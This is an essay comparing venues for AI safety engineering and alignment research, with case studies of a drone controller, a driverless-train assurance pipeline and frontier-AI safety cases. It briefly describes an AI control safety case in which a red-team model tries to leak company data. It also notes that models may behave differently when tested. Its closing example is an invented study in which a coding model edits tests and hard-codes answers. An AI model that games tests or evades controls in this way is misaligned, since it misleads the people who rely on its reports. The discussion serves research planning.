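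Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) measured the gap directly in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*. They trained a drone controller in simulation by reinforcement learning and then flew it outdoors, where it strayed about twice as far from its path as it had in simulation. Whether that is dangerous depends on how close the drone is to obstacles. One cause of the differences was that the real drone was in a flight mode that turned it to face its next waypoint. The researchers found that the controller itself seemed to counteract disturbances correctly, so the simulation had been a fair guide to some of its behaviour.

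Later work at York, where Ryan was based, has made simulated testing more systematic. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) presents a method that generates varied test cases for a mine drone, monitors its behaviour and detects safety violations. This addresses situations that nobody thought to simulate, but it does not make the simulated dust more realistic.

### A pipeline for a driverless train

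The second case report comes from safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains. Unlike many automated metros, these trains would run on open tracks, so they need a system that detects people and objects ahead. *Continuous Development and Safety Assurance Pipeline for ML-Based Systems* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2024) describes the software pipeline for developing that system. The pipeline implements a process from *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), by some of the same researchers. MLOps is the practice of developing, releasing and updating machine learning models as one continuous cycle.

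Each retraining requires new evidence, so the pipeline repeats many of the checks automatically and stores the results for the safety case. Some steps still need people. For example, an expert has to interpret the three-dimensional histograms of data quality that one tool produces.

Two Siemens engineers, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), later reported in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* how far this got them. They worked from a list of 22 ways AI can undermine safety, such as wrong labels in training data or a lack of robustness, and could name suitable tests, reviews or documents for 17 of them. They set aside one, concept drift, on the grounds that people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. That is true of people, but the things they ride on or leave on the track may well change. The other four remained open.

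| Concern | Why it remained open |
|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Nobody had shown convincingly how to rule it out |
| Unreliability in rare cases | It needs a way to find the rare cases and a reliable out-of-distribution detector |
| Uncertainty in the model's outputs | The project did not work on it |
| Changes in the data during operation | Methods existed, but the project had not applied them to the train |

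The first is the reality gap again. The second depends on the kind of detector that Kirchheim, one of the pipeline's thirteen authors, was developing separately. All four concern the difference between the developers' data and what the train will meet on the line, so the figure of 17 out of 22 makes the safety case look more complete than it is.

Even for the 17, someone has to decide in each case what result is good enough. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend leaving that decision to a team of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists, and they concede that it may be impossible to determine how a given problem affects the safety of the whole train.

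The project produced an example safety case, limited to certain functions, and had it assessed. Most research projects don't get that far, but the assessment was not permission to run a train. Zeller and Schnitzer still described the link between machine learning and railway approval as an unsolved problem.

### Language models as tools for safety engineers

Some researchers who use language models for safety engineering publish at neighbouring workshops instead of WAISE. *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic* (2024), by Clegg, Habli and McDermid, was a SASSUR paper, according to dblp. Shentu and Trapp's work on generating fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to combinations of causes, appeared in the Stockholm volume, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops. Proceedings* (2026). That volume covers WAISE and five other workshops, so it too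 may have been presented at a workshop other than WAISE.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects results from this field. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a language model's answers about hazards. Charalampidou and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 list potentially unsafe control actions, and experts had to correct about half of them. Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP, a method from the process industries for identifying how a plant might deviate from its design, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a ranking, and a result for ChatGPT-4 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

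Siddique's main concern is that an engineer who begins with a machine's list of hazards may spend the time checking that list and look less hard for what it omits. Better models would not remove this problem. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of a system's hazards and a model finds 60%. If they work separately and miss hazards independently, together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 88%. If the engineer sees the model's list first and then finds only a fifth of what it lacks, the total is 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 68%, which is less than the engineer would find alone.

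Siddique therefore favours arrangements in which people do their own analysis before they see the machine's. This is sensible advice and easy to follow, but his argument rests on a mathematical model, not a trial. His figure of 60% to 70% for the share of engineers' time spent on checking is an estimate. The 88% also assumes that engineer and machine do not share blind spots, but a machine trained on engineers' reports may well share them.

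A trial would be difficult because nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to check answers against. Siddique points out that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. Researchers could use a system whose accidents are already known, but a language model may have been trained on the accident reports. They could also plant faults in a new design, but that would measure only how well people find the kinds of fault researchers think to plant.

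### From components and projects to a system in use

Experiments like the one on pedestrians are easier to check than case reports. Another team can download the same images, run its own detector and see whether a second signal still catches the misses. The comparison is also fairer than in a case report, because only one thing changes at a time. But the result covers only a detector on a particular set of images, not braking distance or what the car does after a warning.

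The train project covers more of the system, including the documents, the people who judge the results and the assessor. It showed which parts of a safety case were still empty after a well-staffed industrial project, and no benchmark could have shown that. But the project had no second train developed without the pipeline, so nobody can say how much safer the pipeline made this one. The engineers were also reporting on their own project, and readers cannot repeat it.

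Neither kind of paper has reported how often the system encounters something unfamiliar, the number most needed for the misses-per-hour calculation. This rate would be much easier to measure than an accident rate. Zeller and Schnitzer mention shadow mode, in which a human drives an ordinary train while the detector runs without controlling anything. If unfamiliar situations came up twice an hour, 1,000 hours of recordings would contain about 2,000 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5%. People would have to review the recordings to find them, because the detector can't reliably count its own misses.

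## WAISE compared with machine learning conferences and alignment forums

A team that made such recordings could submit them to WAISE in several forms. In the 2024 call, WAISE allowed full papers up to 12 pages and position papers up to 6, including references. Doctoral students could describe their thesis research in 6 to 8 pages, and anyone could propose a talk in a two-page abstract. The organisers seem to have been relaxed about these limits, since some printed papers exceeded them.

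At least three people reviewed each paper. The review was single-blind, so reviewers knew who the authors were, but authors did not know who the reviewers were. Papers were due on 5 May and decisions on 31 May, so the review took less than four weeks. Authors then had ten days to send a final version. That is enough time to clarify an argument but rarely enough to run a new experiment, so reviewers mostly have to judge the evidence already in the paper.

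For 2026, SafeComp set similar rules for all its workshops, requiring at least three independent reviewers and offering publication in Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science (LNCS) for full papers of 6 to 12 pages (SafeComp, 2026). The rules don't guarantee publication for shorter papers. The call for DAIES, the new workshop on AI in embedded devices, invited short papers too but mentioned publication only for full ones (SafeComp, 2026). Anyone planning a short position paper should ask the organisers first whether Springer will print it.

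The workshop day in Valencia cost 250 euros, or 350 after 14 July, according to SafeComp. Students could attend for 195 euros, but each paper needed one registration at the general rate, and an author had to present it. Springer normally charges readers for LNCS papers, so those without a subscription depend on authors to post a free copy.

### How selective it is, and who comes

The published acceptance figures cover the whole workshops volume, not WAISE alone. The 2018 volume, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security SAFECOMP 2018 Workshops*, contained 28 full papers and 21 short ones (Gallina, Skavhaug and colleagues, 2018). For Florence in 2024, the editors accepted 36 of 64 submissions to four workshops, or 56% (Ceccarelli, Trapp and colleagues, 2024, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops*). For Stockholm in 2025, they accepted 43 of 61 submissions to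 six workshops, or 70%, according to the catalogue entry for *European Research and Innovation Projects in the Field of Dependable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a paper in that year's volume. With numbers this small, the rise could easily be chance.

WAISE's own acceptance rate for the Florence volume could have been anywhere from 28% to 100%. WAISE had 11 of the volume's 36 papers, and the four workshops together rejected 28. The rate would be 28% (11 out of 39) if all the rejected papers had been submitted to WAISE, and 100% if none had.

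WAISE has a small audience. According to SafeComp, the conference in Stockholm had 140 participants, and the workshops brought the total to 198, about 60% of them from outside Sweden. Eight workshops ran in parallel, so even if everyone had attended one, they would have had an average of about 25 people each. But half of the participants came from industry, and an author whose work is meant for trains or cars may learn more from a few people who have to get such machines approved than from a large room of AI researchers.

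### Workshops and tracks at AI conferences

Two related workshops, AISafety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and SafeAI at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), used to bring safety engineers to a bigger AI audience. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin helped organise both, and WAISE. SafeAI received 48 submissions in 2023 and accepted 17 full papers and 11 posters, according to *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* by Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023). AISafety received only 11 submissions in 2024 and accepted eight, according to *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* by Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024). Both workshops used single-blind review by at least two people and published in CEUR, a free online series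 of workshop proceedings.

AISafety and SafeAI do not seem to have run in 2026. AISafety is not on the list of that year's IJCAI workshops, and SafeAI is not among the 52 workshops that AIhub listed for AAAI. A 2025 workshop at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, was also called SafeAI, but it is a separate event. Newer workshops cover some of the same topics. IJCAI's *TRUST-AI 2026* (2026) received 45 submissions and gave authors a decision 24 days after the deadline.

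The main AI conferences take longer to decide on papers. Authors submitting to the main track of AAAI's February 2027 conference had to send their papers by 28 July 2026 and wait until 30 November for a final decision, 125 days later, although AAAI planned to send the first rejections in September. AAAI also has a track on alignment, with a wait of 101 days. That track's reviewers consider whether a paper is new, how well the authors tested their work, and whether it engages with earlier alignment research, according to the call from AAAI (2026). The last criterion could count against a safety engineer whose paper presents a good monitor but cites mostly railway standards.

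Both tracks and WAISE are archival, so a paper enters a permanent, citable record and its authors usually cannot publish it again elsewhere. The 2025 alignment track has its own issue of the proceedings, published by AAAI. Many workshops at AI conferences are non-archival so that authors can get comments on unfinished work and still publish it later. For example, the *Call for Papers* for one AAAI 2026 workshop treats submissions as non-archival.

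Practice varies, though. A health workshop at the same conference published its papers with Springer, and one on financial services accepted 22 of 57 submissions (Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*). That 39% acceptance rate is well below the rate for either recent SAFECOMP workshops volume, so a workshop at a big conference is not necessarily easier to get into.

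### The Alignment Forum and a new journal

Alignment researchers often skip these steps. They put a paper on the preprint server arXiv, which checks submissions only lightly, and discuss it on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. This takes days at most, but the feedback is uneven. According to *An Alignment Journal features and policies*, a post by the founders of a new journal, a few papers attract deep scrutiny but most get little expert review.

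They also say that workshops have "poor quality filters", cost a lot to attend and provide no formal publication that would help a researcher's career. The last complaint does not apply to WAISE, but the one about cost does, at least for anyone who has to fly to Europe. It is hard to tell whether WAISE has poor quality filters without knowing what it rejects.

The Alignment Journal's founders plan to pay reviewers, name them, and have them write a second abstract that summarizes the paper for readers, as they explained in *An Alignment Journal coming soon*. The journal started with eight senior editors. Manuscripts under review will appear on its website, where people can volunteer to review them, and the founders planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, according to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*. The journal is too new for anyone to know how fast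 it is or how much employers will value a paper published there.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI also runs a new annual conference. It held the second one in Paris in February 2026, according to DFKI's *IASEAI'2026 conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI* (2026).

| Venue | Review | Time to decision | Archival | Main readers | Work that fits |
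|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE | At least three reviewers, single-blind | 26 days (2024) | Yes, with Springer | Safety engineers, many from industry | Safety arguments, monitors, industrial cases |
| AISafety and SafeAI | At least two reviewers, single-blind | Neither listed for 2026 | Yes, free online | AI researchers and safety engineers | Robustness, assurance of learned components |
| AAAI main and alignment tracks | Peer review, with a chance to reply | 125 and 101 days (2026) | Yes | AI researchers | New methods and thorough experiments |
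| Other workshops at AI conferences | Varies | 24 days at TRUST-AI | Often not | Specialists in one topic | Early results |
| Alignment Forum and arXiv | None required, comments afterwards | Days at most | No | Alignment researchers | New ideas, urgent results |
| Alignment Journal | Paid, named reviewers | No record yet | Yes | Alignment researchers | Theory and other foundational work |

### Whether the communities read each other

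There is only limited evidence that safety engineers and AI researchers rarely read each other's work, though the table may suggest it. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, searched 16 journals and conferences for papers from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 on machine learning and safety. In the safety journals and conferences, 51 papers used machine learning as a tool for analysing safety, and only 15 dealt with the safety of systems that contain it. The machine learning conferences had 19 papers on the safety of such systems.

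The machine learning conferences published slightly more papers on WAISE's subject than the safety conferences. This is some evidence against Askarpour and colleagues' conclusion that machine learning researchers tend to ignore the effect of their work on safety. They could reply that the machine learning conferences publish far more papers overall, so 19 is a tiny share.

The counts are rough. The figures for the separate communities add up to 41 papers on the safety of learned components, but the total given in the text is 36. The search also relied on words in titles, so it included two papers about "safe screening", which speeds up a statistical calculation by discarding variables that cannot affect the result and is unrelated to preventing harm. More fundamentally, Askarpour and colleagues counted what people wrote about, not whom they cited, so the survey cannot establish which researchers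 read each other's work.

SafeAI's 2023 programme is better evidence of contact, though it covers only one event. Stuart Russell discussed alignment on a panel there and co-wrote a paper on learning rewards from several teachers. Ibrahim Habli of York co-wrote a paper on assurance, and Martin Rothfelder of Siemens spoke about the driverless train project. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote a paper on attacking reinforcement learning systems, now co-chairs AAAI's alignment track. If SafeAI has ended, these people have lost one of the few places where they met.

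Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, oppose the increasingly popular view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read and whom they work with. In their view, any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. WAISE's organisers would partly agree, since the 2024 call lists algorithmic bias and discrimination, but none of the eleven papers in Florence seems to have been about either.

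### Safety cases for frontier AI

Alignment researchers have borrowed the safety case from engineers, which is the clearest sign that they read engineers' work. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposes four arguments that a developer could make about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The second is that controls around the model would prevent a catastrophe even if it were able to cause one. The third is that the model is trustworthy even if the controls might fail. The fourth, for when people can no longer judge trustworthiness themselves, relies on the judgment of an AI adviser that has earned their trust.

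Safety engineers object that this leaves out much of the original method. A general-purpose model has no single use or environment for a safety case to address, since the same model may help with homework and run a company's servers. Habli and colleagues at York argued in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that a safety case has to cover the whole system in its context, whether the model inside it is narrow or general.

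The argument from inability partly addresses this. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, it does not matter who uses it or where. The argument holds for a single well-defined harm if the testers brought out the model's full abilities, but it does not cover harms nobody thought to test, and it fails once the model is capable enough to help.

The engineers can also object to the evidence. Unlike a brake, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. AAAI's call for alignment papers includes the question of what happens to measurement "when systems recognize that they are being tested". Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried to get around the problem in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), which imagines an AI agent that could leak confidential data from the company using it. A team of testers builds a model that tries as hard as it can to steal the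 data. The developers then measure how often the controls stop that model, rather than whether the agent behaves well in tests.

This is much closer to how engineers test a monitor, and it has the same limits. If 1,000 attempted thefts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The test environment is only a copy of the company, so there is a reality gap, as there was with the drone. The testers must also be at least as good at stealing data as the real agent, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve.

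One paper at Valencia described how to extract "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a safety argument, from reports of accidents and incidents. Engineers have decades of such reports for aircraft and trains, but frontier developers have very few for their models.

### Competition at SAFECOMP

WAISE also competes with its host conference, SafeComp. SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* lists 23 regular papers at the 2026 main conference, ten of them with AI or some form of machine learning in the title. Simon Burton chaired the session on AI-based systems. A further 30 papers were position papers, which were presented in three half-hour slots, at about three minutes each, followed by a poster session. They included a paper by Benjamin Herd, Mario Trapp and others on a subjective logic method for autonomous systems, and a paper by Castillo-Effen.

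Of the new workshops, DAIES is the closest rival to WAISE. Its topics include out-of-distribution detection, monitoring of the operational design domain and safe fallback, according to SafeComp. These topics would all suit WAISE, and the two workshops ran at the same time, so nobody could attend both in full. Another group announced a workshop at SafeComp, the *1st International Workshop on Assuring AI-Enabled Distributed Systems in Safety-Critical Domains*, but it is not on the final list.

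Other dependability conferences have similar workshops. DSN's workshop on dependable and secure machine learning, *DSML 2026*, is in its ninth edition, as is WAISE. EDCC, a European conference on dependable computing, publishes papers from its workshop on AI safety and security in the conference's companion proceedings, according to the University of Kent's *About AI-SS 2026*.

### Where two invented papers should go

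The first paper describes a runtime monitor for a warehouse robot. The robot travels at 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to react to a person, the robot covers 0.6 metres before it starts to brake and another metre before it stops. The monitor therefore has to detect people at least 1.6 metres away.

This paper should go to WAISE. Reviewers there are likely to ask how often the monitor misses someone at 1.6 metres, and whether it depends on the same camera as the robot's navigation. The answers determine whether the robot is safe. Reviewers at a machine learning conference are more likely to ask whether the detection method is new and beats others on a public benchmark, and a sound monitor built from familiar parts could fail on both counts.

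DAIES would be the better choice if most of the work went into making the monitor run on the robot's small processor. A team that would rather reach AI researchers could consider the workshop on Safe Physical AI, first held at IJCAI in 2026, which listed runtime verification and safety shields among its topics. SAFECOMP's main conference accepts practical experience reports, so it would suit a team with a year of data from a working warehouse.

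The second paper is about reward hacking. Researchers trained a language model to write software by rewarding it whenever a program passed its tests. In 40 of 500 tasks, the model changed the tests and left the bug in place. The researchers then blocked edits to the tests, and in 15 tasks the model wrote programs that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers.

AAAI's alignment track suits this paper best. Its call covers reward modelling and how researchers know that an evaluation measures what they think it does. The deadline for the 2027 conference has passed, so the authors would have to wait for the next one. In the meantime, they should put the paper on arXiv and a summary on the Alignment Forum, after checking AAAI's rules on preprints. Other teams could then try the experiment on newer models within days. The model in the paper may be out of date by the conference.

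WAISE is a weaker choice, even though its 2024 call lists reward hacking. Safety engineers would want to know what hazard an edited test leads to, and the paper identifies none because the programs do not control anything. The paper would belong at WAISE if the model had written the warehouse robot's braking software and changed a test that the robot failed. The robot might then need 2.5 metres to stop while its monitor still used a stopping distance of 1.6 metres.
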